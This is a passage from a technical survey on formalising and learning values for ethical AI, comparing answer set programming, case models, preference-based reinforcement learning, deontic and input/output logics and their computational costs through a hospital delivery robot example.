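A rule that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable does not settle which action to take when several are acceptable or none is. The robot also needs priorities, which a program can learn in answer set programming (ASP). A designer describes a problem in rules, and each solution is a set of true propositions called an answer set. Weak constraints rank the solutions. Each constraint has a condition, a weight and a priority level, and if a solution meets the condition, the weight is added to that solution's total for that level. The solver searches for the solution with the lowest totals, comparing higher priority levels first and using lower levels only to break ties.

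Three weak constraints, each with a weight of 1, give the robot's usual four verdicts:

- Level 3: dangerous
- Level 2: urgent and delayed
- Level 1: annoyed

Law, Russo and Broda (2015) showed in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* how to learn weak constraints from comparisons between solutions. The two descriptions being compared may leave some facts open, so several solutions can fit each one. A comparison is "cautious" if every solution that fits the first description must be preferred to every solution that fits the second, and "brave" if this must hold for at least one pair. A cautious comparison is an every–every preference, so recording the ward sister's remark about courtesy as one would put courtesy above safety.

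The program ILASP2 looks for the shortest set of constraints that fits the positive examples and brave comparisons. If the set breaks a cautious comparison, ILASP2 records the pair of solutions responsible and rules out every set that fails on that pair. This is much faster than rejecting sets one at a time, as an earlier version did. When learning the rules of sudoku, the earlier version went through 332,437 faulty sets and took 486 seconds, while ILASP2 needed nine recorded failures and 0.7 seconds.

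Law and colleagues tested the method on an academic's preferences among 512 interview timetables. They randomly generated 100 sets of preferences, each with one to three constraints, and gave ILASP2 comparisons consistent with each set. From about ten comparisons, it learned to rank pairs of timetables with 90% accuracy. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) reports a similar use for learning a traveller's preferences among journeys.

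A committee's comparisons might contradict each other, unlike those in the timetable test. If the members cautiously prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of weak constraints can fit all three preferences. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for the existence of a solution in a related setting, where rules have degrees of certainty.

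Consistent comparisons can still fit more than one set of values. The robot's four verdicts also fit two constraints that never mention danger: "urgent, delayed and not near the theatre" at level 2 and "annoyed" at level 1. This set has four conditions, as does the one about safety, so preferring shorter answers doesn't help a program choose between them. The two sets give different verdicts if the horn would startle a frail patient far from the theatre during an urgent delivery. The safety set makes the robot ask, and the other makes it sound the horn. The committee therefore needs to judge a case in which the horn is dangerous for some reason other than the theatre.

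Learning from real people is harder. For *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues had 54 people each sort 21 recipes, giving 210 comparisons per person. They trained a neural network on each person's answers, and the networks predicted about 83% of held-out answers on average. They then used ILASP to find weak constraints that imitated the ten most accurate networks. One typical result, from the highest priority level down, penalises dairy in first courses, then penalises stewing, then favours difficult recipes, meat and vegetables.

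These constraints are easy to read but matched the networks' predictions only about 70% of the time. Running time grew exponentially with the number of comparisons and the number of constraints allowed. Fossemò and colleagues reduced it by compressing the recipe features first, which also improved the match overall.

### Arguing from a ranked set of cases

A program can also keep the cases and reason from them directly. Verheij (2016), in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, calls a finite set of cases with a preference ordering a case model. Each case is a consistent formula, no two cases can be true together, and the ordering leaves no pair incomparable. An argument goes from premises to a conclusion and may go beyond what the premises entail. The case model determines how strong it is:

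- The argument is coherent if at least one case entails both the premises and the conclusion.
- It is presumptively valid if one such case is at least as preferred as every case that entails the premises.
- It is conclusive if it is coherent and every case that entails the premises also entails the conclusion.

In one of Verheij's examples, a risk of collision presumptively supports stopping abruptly. If someone is driving close behind, the conclusion changes to braking carefully.

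For the blocked robot, the hospital could rank four cases from most to least preferred: (routine, far, ask), (routine, near, ask), (urgent, near, ask) and (urgent, far, horn). Each case also rules out the action it doesn't include, either ask or horn.

| Premises | Conclusion | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| near the theatre | ask | conclusive |
| urgent and far | horn | conclusive |
| urgent | ask | presumptively valid |
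| urgent | horn | coherent only |
| routine | horn | not coherent |

If the robot knows only that the delivery is urgent, it presumes that it should ask. If the last two cases were swapped, it would presume that it should use the horn, so the ordering determines what the robot does when information is missing. In the collision example, the top case is the normal situation, while in another example the ordering represents how a driver values speed and safety. If a designer uses one ordering for both purposes, the robot may treat a common situation as a valuable one.

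Case models also handle new facts poorly. If the robot adds "it is raining" to its premises, no argument from those premises is coherent, because no case mentions rain and so none entails them. The rule learned by ILP would still apply because it has no condition about the weather. Verheij's method is therefore better for explaining decisions about familiar situations than for extending them to unfamiliar ones.

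### Learning values from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, and preference-based reinforcement learning infers one from comparisons between courses of action. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the last two. They first learn what counts as promoting each value from comparisons that state how much better one course of action is than another. They then learn from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value.

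The first test involves simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise who balance professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible. Neural networks learned the two values from 10,000 pairs of action sequences and ranked more than 98% of new pairs correctly, whatever the balance between the values. The method also recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to the two values to within 0.002.

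The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. With 7,000 comparisons, the learned values ranked every test pair correctly. The method learned the weights less reliably. For one simulated driver with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. An agent using the learned weights still chose almost the same routes, because cars tend to use less fuel on the faster roads in this network. But if the driver switched to a car that used less energy on slow roads, the two sets of weights could lead to different routes.

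These results are close to a best case because the simulated agents followed their values consistently, the comparisons gave exact degrees of preference, and the second stage used the agents' complete decision policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. The weights are also fixed, so the hospital robot would need either different weights for urgent and routine deliveries or a measure of punctuality that penalises lateness more when the blood is urgent.

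| Study | Data | Result | What an engineer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Anderson | six judged cases for driving | 88% agreement from ethicists, over four domains | clauses, each traceable to cases |
| Law and colleagues | about ten simulated comparisons | 90% of pairs ranked correctly | a few ranked constraints |
| Fossemò and colleagues | 45 to 190 pairs labelled by a neural network | about 70% agreement with the network | up to five constraints |
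| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 7,000 to 10,000 simulated comparisons | 98% to 100% of pairs ranked correctly | weights, but not always what each value means |

The tasks differ too much for the percentages to show which method is more accurate. The difference in how much data the methods use is also smaller than it looks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value is a weighted sum of n known features, comparing n + 1 well-chosen courses of action is enough to learn it. The road network has three features, so four routes could be enough in principle. Much of the advantage of rules comes from people choosing informative features and cases in advance.

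A designer can also use readable rules to train an agent whose behaviour is not readable. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* assigns a judge to each value. The judge uses written rules to label each part of an action moral, immoral or neutral. Its score is the share of non-neutral labels that are moral, or 0.5 if all are neutral, and the agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores. People can inspect what the training rewards, but not whether the agent has learned it. Averaging also loses the priorities between values. Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn would earn the same reward however urgent the delivery, because each satisfies only one of the two values, courtesy and punctuality.

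### Language models and logical rules

Most hospitals write their rules in English, and a language model could translate them into logic. Suppose a notice reads "Horns only for urgent deliveries away from theatres". The correct translation is horn → (urgent ∧ ¬theatre). A model that reverses the arrow produces (urgent ∧ ¬theatre) → horn, which requires the horn on urgent deliveries away from theatres and permits it in every other case. A solver would accept either formula, since both are consistent. The episodes the committee judged would reveal the error, because the reversed formula permits the horn in all three episodes where the committee objected to it.

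*VACS* uses formal rules to check a language model's reasoning. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold before a step, this condition must hold after it". One, for instance, forbids any step that contradicts an established fact. The system works as follows:

1. It extracts a structured step from the model's text, consisting of an operation, its inputs and a claim.
2. A verifier checks the step against the rules.
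3. If the step fails, the system generates alternatives and discards those that also fail.
4. It chooses the remaining step that is closest in meaning to the original and best supported by the facts, or abstains if none remains.

In tests, VACS correctly answered 85.4% of medical questions, 95.0% of mathematical ones and 90.0% of cybersecurity ones, more than the systems it was compared with, and logical inconsistencies fell almost to zero. These figures do not include an error rate for the extraction in step 1. If the extraction misrepresents what the model wrote, the verifier checks the wrong step. The guarantee also covers only the alternatives the system generates, which may not include a correct one.

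For a safety-critical robot, it is more worrying that VACS leaves out the rules for any value an agent gives little weight. An agent that gives safety little weight therefore gets no safety rule at this stage. Safety can return when the panel agrees on an answer, but only if another member gives it enough weight. A hospital should apply its safety rules to every agent, whatever the agent's learned values.

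### Do rules oversimplify values?

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, object to treating values as static or singular, because values change over time, depend on context and can support or oppose each other. The same abstract value can also support opposite conclusions. One person may defend a polluting factory as good for the community because it provides jobs, while another condemns it as bad for the community because it pollutes. A rule that decides the case for one of them leaves out part of what the other means by "good for the community".

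The criticism of the robot's rule for the horn is fair, but it applies equally to fixed learned weights. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people also make short-term compromises. An employee who values transparency may withhold information from a client during negotiations because a manager asks her to. A program that learned only from her behaviour in those weeks could infer that she cares little about transparency, whereas she could at least object to a written rule.

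Nobody can write every exception into a rule, so Dyoub and colleagues have a program learn rules from cases. This reduces the work, but the learned rules can still miss exceptions, because the program cannot add a condition about frail patients if no one recorded whether any were present.

Defenders of rules answer that learned behaviour is hard to inspect. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the values of agents built on 14 language models, using more than 60,000 runs on 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. Another language model scored the behaviour against criteria that psychologists had checked. The agents' values differed from those the same models expressed in multiple-choice answers. They also changed with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. A hospital that tests a model in one harness therefore cannot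 assume that the results will hold in another.

The evidence suggests that rules are easier to inspect than networks, provided the agent actually follows those rules. An engineer can find the conflict between lane-keeping and harm in GenEth's principle by reading five conditions, but could not find the roughly 1% to 2% of pairs that the firefighters' networks rank wrongly by reading the networks. Rules extracted from a network afterwards offer much less assurance, given the 70% agreement for recipes. These results do not establish that a short list of rules can represent everything people mean by safety or courtesy.

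For the robot, it makes sense to write the safety rule by hand as a hard constraint and learn the ranking of courtesy and punctuality from judged deliveries. ASP allows both in one program. The hospital should record the date of each judgment. If staff become less tolerant of noise, a new judgment may contradict an old one. A program like GenEth would then prompt for another feature or a wider scale, but it may be right to delete the old case instead, because the staff's standards have changed.

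## Choosing a language that is expressive enough and still computable

A hospital that is moving its operating theatre may be able to tell the robot only that the theatre is now in the east or west wing. This can be recorded with a formula containing "or", though not on a floor plan, which has to show the theatre in one place. But the robot then has to work through both cases before it uses its horn. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that such trade-offs are unavoidable, because the more a language can express, the harder it can be to work out what follows from statements in it.

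Expressive power, they write, determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". In one of their examples, a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, and a program counts the courses by counting rows. Suppose someone adds that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is also a computer science course, but that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. There are then three courses, but the program can't get that answer by counting rows, because a row cannot express "or". It has to rule out csc149 and conclude that csc148 is the third course.

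First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to propositional logic and can express much more. No algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is a theorem, and the same limit applies to any language that can express as much, including English. Levesque and Brachman imagine a robot that calls a reasoning program to find out where its umbrella is. If the program gets stuck on a difficult but minor question, the robot cannot act. A time limit guarantees some reply, if only "unknown", but then nobody can specify in advance which questions the robot will be able to answer.

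These are worst cases, and a program may answer most questions quickly. The blocked corridor example has only 64 worlds, so almost any language would work. The choice matters more for a hospital with thirty values and hundreds of propositions.

### Expressiveness, length and computation

A language for preferences can be costly in three ways. It may be unable to express a preference at all, it may need an enormous statement to do so, or it may express the preference briefly but make options hard to compare. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, studied the first two costs for languages in which a designer lists propositional goals. Several of these languages correspond to methods already applied to the robot:

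- Summed weights: add up the weights of the violated goals and prefer the lowest total.
- Worst violation: look only at the most important violated goal, as pessimistic utility does when the outcome is known.
- Priority levels: compare the satisfied goals level by level, either by counting them or by inclusion.
- Ceteris paribus statements: compare options that differ only in specified ways.

Summed weights, worst violations and counted priority levels can each express exactly the preorders in which every two worlds are comparable. Inclusion and ceteris paribus statements can each express every preorder. For inclusion, the designer can add, for each world w, a goal that is true in exactly the worlds at least as good as w. A world v then satisfies every goal that w satisfies exactly when v is at least as good as w. This takes one goal per world, so twenty propositions would require over a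 million goals.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore also ask which orderings each language can express in a statement whose length grows only polynomially with the number of propositions. One test is to rank all worlds without ties. If the weights of violated goals are summed, n goals weighted 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough for n propositions, because every set of violated goals has a different total. If only the worst violation counts, k goals can separate at most k + 1 levels, so twenty propositions require 1,048,575 goals.

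Other orderings are shorter to express in other languages. Suppose each world is as good as its opposite, in which every proposition has the other truth value, and cannot be compared with any other world. With inclusion, a designer can express this ordering in 2(n − 1) goals. For each neighbouring pair of propositions, one goal requires the two to have the same truth value and another requires them to differ. No ceteris paribus statement of polynomial size expresses the same ordering. A hospital would have no use for this ordering, but it proves that translating preferences into another language can make them unmanageably long.

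Coste-Marquis and colleagues conclude that no language is the most succinct overall. The worst-violation language is among the least succinct, because its statements have short translations into almost all the others. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also show that a designer can rewrite counted priority levels as summed weights without making them much longer, but leave open whether the reverse is always possible.

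The third cost is computation. Lang (2003), in *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, studied it for groups that vote on combinations, such as a menu with a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine. With six choices for each, there are already 1,296 menus, too many for a voter to rank one by one. Three of the problems also matter for a robot:

| Language | Compare two options | Check that no option beats a given one | Find out whether some unbeaten option has a given property |
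|---|---|---|---|
| Summed weights | P | co-NP-complete | at most Δ₂-complete |
| Priority levels, counted | P | co-NP-complete | Δ₂-complete |
| Priority levels, inclusion | P | co-NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Ceteris paribus statements | PSPACE-complete | co-NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

Δ₂ contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if a satisfiability solver answers each of its calls in a single step. For Σ₂, the program may also guess a solution before it calls the solver. The last column would apply if the hospital asked whether at least one of the robot's best plans avoids the laundry. With weights, the program can find the lowest possible total, then look for a plan with that total that avoids the laundry. With inclusion, there may be many incomparable best plans and no single score to search for.

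For ceteris paribus statements, comparing two options is harder than checking that an option is unbeaten. A comparison may require an exponentially long chain of improvements, but a single improvement shows that an option is beaten. This assumes that every step in the chain is permitted. In constrained CP-nets, a chain may pass through forbidden outcomes, which makes the problem harder.

These results refine Levesque and Brachman's trade-off. Comparing two options is easy with inclusion statements but PSPACE-complete with ceteris paribus statements, even though both can express the same preorders. Complexity is also relative to the length of the input. A complete list of a million ranked worlds makes every comparison trivial, but only because whoever wrote the list has already ranked them.

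### A logic that gives up expressiveness on purpose

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) deliberately start from a small language. The formula Oω means ω is obligatory, and Fω means ω is forbidden. ω must be an atomic proposition or another norm, never a compound such as "ask or horn". This restriction follows Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that treats each command as having a single goal.

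Conditional norms need separate treatment. If "when there is a fire, sound the horn" meant "fire → O horn", it would be true on every day without a fire, whatever the hospital's rules were. The designer instead lists each conditional norm, as O(horn | fire). If the norm is on the list and there is a fire, O horn follows. The horn can be both obligatory and forbidden without the formulas contradicting each other, so a conflict between norms does not make everything provable.

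Reasoning in this part of the language is no harder than in propositional logic. A program treats "O horn" and "O(horn | fire)" as ordinary atomic propositions, adds one implication for each conditional norm, and calls a standard solver. Satisfiability is therefore NP-complete.

The designer can no longer write that the robot is obliged to ask or sound the horn. This restriction avoids Ross's paradox, an odd inference in many deontic logics from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it". A designer who needs the disjunction can introduce an atomic proposition "signal", require that the robot signals exactly when it asks or sounds the horn, and make "signal" obligatory. An obligation to do two things becomes two obligations, so the designer has to split compound values such as "safe ∧ courteous" or give them their own names. A norm's content also may not be a belief,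 so the robot cannot have an obligation to know where it is. Without temporal operators, the designer cannot directly express the rule about closing an outside door immediately after opening it.

The full version adds beliefs, which unlike knowledge can be false. Bφ means the agent believes φ, and B̂φ means it cannot rule φ out. In the paper's example, a car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but not if a cyclist is on that side. The penalty is 1 for breaking the first norm and 2 for breaking the second. If the car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there, it assumes the worst and stays in place, which is the wrong choice if there is no cyclist.

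### The robot with weighted norms

An agent in this framework chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. The robot's weights are 10 for safety, 3 for punctuality and 2 for courtesy. The rule defining its possible decisions, that it must either ask or sound the horn, may mention only things the robot decides. It therefore cannot express that the horn is dangerous near the theatre. The simplest solution is to attach the values directly to the actions:

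- F(horn | B̂theatre), weight 10: do not sound the horn if the theatre might be near.
- F ask, weight 3: do not ask, because asking makes the delivery late.
- F horn, weight 2: do not sound the horn, because it annoys people.

On an urgent delivery, the robot calculates these costs:

| Location | Belief | Cost of asking | Cost of the horn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from theatre | far | 3 | 2 | horn |
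| Near theatre | near | 3 | 12 | ask |
| Far from theatre | unsure | 3 | 12 | ask |
| Near theatre | far | 3 | 2 | horn |

For routine deliveries, the designer can replace the second norm with two norms, F(ask | B urgent) with weight 3 and F(ask | ¬B urgent) with weight 1. The robot then reaches the same four verdicts as the lexicographic ranking whenever its beliefs are correct, and nobody has to change the weights between deliveries.

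In the last row, the robot wrongly believes it is far from the theatre and endangers a patient. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish a decision's cost given the agent's beliefs from its cost given the facts. If the safety norm were F(horn | theatre), the horn's cost would be 2 given the robot's beliefs but 12 given the facts, and the difference would reveal the error. Under the norm in the table, both costs are 2, because that norm applies only if the robot considers it possible that the theatre is near. An audit that counted violations of this norm would therefore miss the error. The hospital should let the robot decide by the norm in the table, but review its decisions afterwards by F(horn | theatre).

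The norms about beliefs are useful because they make the decision easier to compute. Weighted partial MaxSAT is a version of the satisfiability problem with hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for violating it. The solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. The translation works as follows:

1. It turns the rule about possible decisions into hard clauses.
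2. For each norm, it adds a new variable and hard clauses that make the variable true exactly when the robot violates the norm.
3. It adds a soft clause against that variable, with the norm's weight as the penalty.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this method finds the decisions that are best according to the agent's beliefs, provided that every possible decision is consistent with the facts and norms, and that the agent's own beliefs and choices determine which norms apply and whether it violates them. If the agent's beliefs about the situation are also correct, those decisions are also best according to the facts. A solver cannot check whether those beliefs are correct for a robot with a faulty position sensor.

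The translation takes polynomial time, so the resulting MaxSAT problem is of manageable size, but solving it may still be slow because MaxSAT is NP-hard. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method. They expect satisfiability in the full language with beliefs to be PSPACE-complete.

### When small violations add up

Weights of 10, 3 and 2 act like a strict ranking as long as the robot can violate each value only once, because 10 is more than 3 + 2 and 3 is more than 2. This can fail on a longer trip. Suppose the robot is carrying four parcels, each with its own deadline, when it meets a patient's bed in a narrow corridor. If it waits, all four parcels are late, for a total penalty of 12. Squeezing past the bed is dangerous but annoys nobody, so the penalty is only 10 and the robot squeezes past.

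To restore strict priority, each weight must exceed the total weight of all lower-ranked violations that could occur together. If the robot can violate each value at most four times on a trip, weights of 25 for safety, 5 for punctuality and 1 for courtesy are enough, because four late parcels and four annoyed visitors add up to only 24. With ten values, the highest weight would be 5⁹ = 1,953,125, which has only seven digits, so the translation from priority levels to weights stays short.

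But the designer has to know the maximum number of violations in advance. With these weights, five late parcels count as much as endangering a patient, and six count more. If the solver minimises violations one priority level at a time, as answer set programming does with weak constraints, the designer doesn't need to know this maximum.

Adding up violations is sometimes appropriate. A hospital may well decide that disturbing a whole ward is worse than one parcel arriving late. With priority levels, lower-priority violations can't add up to outweigh a higher-priority one, which Lang considers a limitation. Lang also considers it a limitation of weights that numbers are hard to get from people. The hospital could put safety on a level of its own and use weights only for the values below it.

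Summed weights also handle duties that arise when an agent breaks another norm. If the robot sounds the horn despite F horn, it may then have a duty to apologise, written O(apologise | horn). If no other norm is involved, the total weight of the violated norms is higher when the robot sounds the horn without apologising than when it sounds it and apologises, whatever the weights are.

### Norms as inputs and outputs

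Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a conditional norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x ought to be the case in situation a. The pair is not a formula and is neither true nor false. The input describes the situation, and the output is the set of obligations that apply in it. Both a and x can be compound formulas, so the hospital can write (blocked, ask ∨ horn).

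Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, shows how to compute the output with a satisfiability solver. A norm applies if the input entails its condition, which the solver can check in one call. The total number of calls depends on the version of the logic:

- The simplest version takes one call per norm.
- A second version treats each obligation as a further input, so the norms (blocked, ask) and (ask, wait) together produce "wait". The program repeats the test until nothing new follows, which takes at most on the order of N² calls for N norms.
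- A third version reasons by cases. If the theatre is in the east or west wing and the robot must drive slowly in either case, it must drive slowly. The program has to list all the smallest contradictory sets of formulas, which can take exponentially many calls.

Steen's program, rio, returns a finite list of obligations from which all the others follow, so the robot doesn't have to guess which obligations to check. If the robot only needs to know whether one obligation applies, direct methods are faster.

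When norms conflict, rio drops as few as possible. Suppose the robot has three unconditional norms, ¬dangerous, ¬delayed and ¬annoyed, and its input describes the corridor near the theatre. It can keep either the safety and courtesy norms or only the punctuality norm. The cautious output contains only what follows from both sets, so the robot cannot choose. The permissive output combines the two sets, which creates obligations the robot cannot all meet. The designer can resolve this by ranking the norms. If the program compares the sets lexicographically, it keeps safety and courtesy, so the robot asks. Far from the theatre on an urgent delivery, it keeps safety and punctuality, so the robot sounds the horn.

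Resolving conflicts also makes it harder to check an obligation. Checking one is co-NP-complete if the program ignores conflicts. If it resolves them, the permissive version is Σ₂-complete and the cautious version is Π₂-complete. In the worst case, rio checks every subset of the norms, which is over a billion subsets for thirty norms.

Steen tested rio on a dispute from 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on a bond-buying programme. Given nine norms and no way to handle conflicts, rio produced a contradiction. The cautious version concluded only that the German court had to follow the ruling if the ruling's method was sound. When one court's view of the method was ranked above the other's, rio reached that court's verdict. The program shows what the disagreement depends on, but a person has to supply the ranking. Steen reports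 no running times and leaves a full evaluation to later work, because there are few benchmarks and no other programs that compute the complete output.

### Higher-order logic as a workbench

LogiKEy, the method used to reconstruct the fox and parrot cases, uses higher-order logic instead of a small language. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes how LogiKEy's developers embedded the main kinds of deontic logic in higher-order logic. A designer can then change one of these logics slightly and use a prover such as Isabelle/HOL or Leo-III to see how this affects the conclusions.

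Higher-order logic, however, is undecidable because it includes first-order logic. If the prover has found nothing after an hour, the conclusion may not follow, or the prover may need more time. Some systems are also hard to embed. Steen points out that the known embedding of input/output logic covers only two of its four basic versions and none of the versions that resolve conflicts.

This makes higher-order logic better suited to design work than to decisions the robot makes while operating. A designer can leave a prover running overnight to test a theory of values, then write the robot's own rules in a less expressive language. Someone still has to check that the rules agree with the theory, but for the blocked robot that means comparing four verdicts.

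### The formalisms compared

In the table, "usual verdicts" means that the robot sounds the horn only on an urgent delivery far from the theatre, and otherwise asks.

| Formalism | What a designer can express | Complexity | Tools | Verdict on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value thresholds | minimum standards for each value | P, once someone has scored the options | Prolog prototype | usual, but rejects both options on an urgent delivery near the theatre |
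| Logic of Evaluation | values, knowledge and the preferences they produce | decidable for one agent; conjectured EXPTIME-complete | proof calculus | no choice, unless the formulas include priorities |
| CP-nets | conditional preferences, all else being equal | best option in linear time without cycles; dominance PSPACE-complete | CRISNER | usual |
| Possibilistic logic | degrees of certainty and priority | about log₂ m solver calls for m degrees | satisfiability solvers | usual if the location is certain; otherwise depends on the degrees |
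| Value-based argumentation | arguments, attacks and each audience's ranking | linear, if audiences rank all values and every cycle of attacks involves different values | short custom program | usual |
| Context guards | utilities that change with the circumstances | up to 2ᵍ combinations to verify for g guards | JUNO, with a model checker | usual |
| Temporal logic with priority levels | values about whole histories | comparing two plans in P; detecting conflicts PSPACE-complete | planners | usual, if urgency changes the degree of morality |
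| Prioritised goals | ranked conditions on outcomes | comparing two options in P; checking the best co-NP-complete | answer set solvers | usual |
| Lightweight deontic logic | conditional norms with atomic contents, and beliefs | NP-complete without beliefs | MaxSAT solvers; translation not yet implemented | usual if the robot's beliefs are correct |
| Input/output logic | conditional norms with compound contents | co-NP-complete; harder with conflicts | rio | no choice until someone ranks the norms, then usual |
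| Higher-order logic | nearly all of the above | undecidable | Isabelle/HOL, Leo-III | same as the logic it embeds |

Most of the formalisms agree because the designer has given each one the same priorities in a different form. The verdicts are therefore a poor basis for choosing between them. It is more useful to start with a few formulas in priority order and ask, in this order, whether the agent needs anything more:

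1. Do the values depend on what happens along the way? If a proposition such as "annoyed" can record it, ordinary formulas are enough. Otherwise the designer needs temporal logic, and detecting conflicts becomes as hard as planning.
2. May many small violations outweigh a large one? If so, use summed weights. If not, keep the priority levels, or use weights with a known limit on the number of violations.
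3. Should some options remain incomparable? A hospital that has not decided between courtesy and punctuality can record this with inclusion or ceteris paribus statements, but someone has to decide before the robot acts.
4. Will the agent be unsure of the facts? If any doubt about the theatre should keep the robot quiet, a norm with B̂ is enough. If strong evidence should count for more than weak evidence, possibilistic logic is a better choice.
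5. Do people with different rankings have to accept the decision? Argumentation can identify the conclusions they share and the objections that divide them.
6. What does the program have to compute while people are waiting? Comparing two prepared plans is usually fast, while proving that no plan could have avoided a violation may have to wait for the inquiry.
7. Are the designers still changing the theory itself? If so, they can test it in higher-order logic before choosing a language for the robot.

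For the blocked robot, the answers lead to three prioritised formulas. The second has urgency as a condition, and there is a rule that the theatre counts as near until the robot can establish that it isn't.
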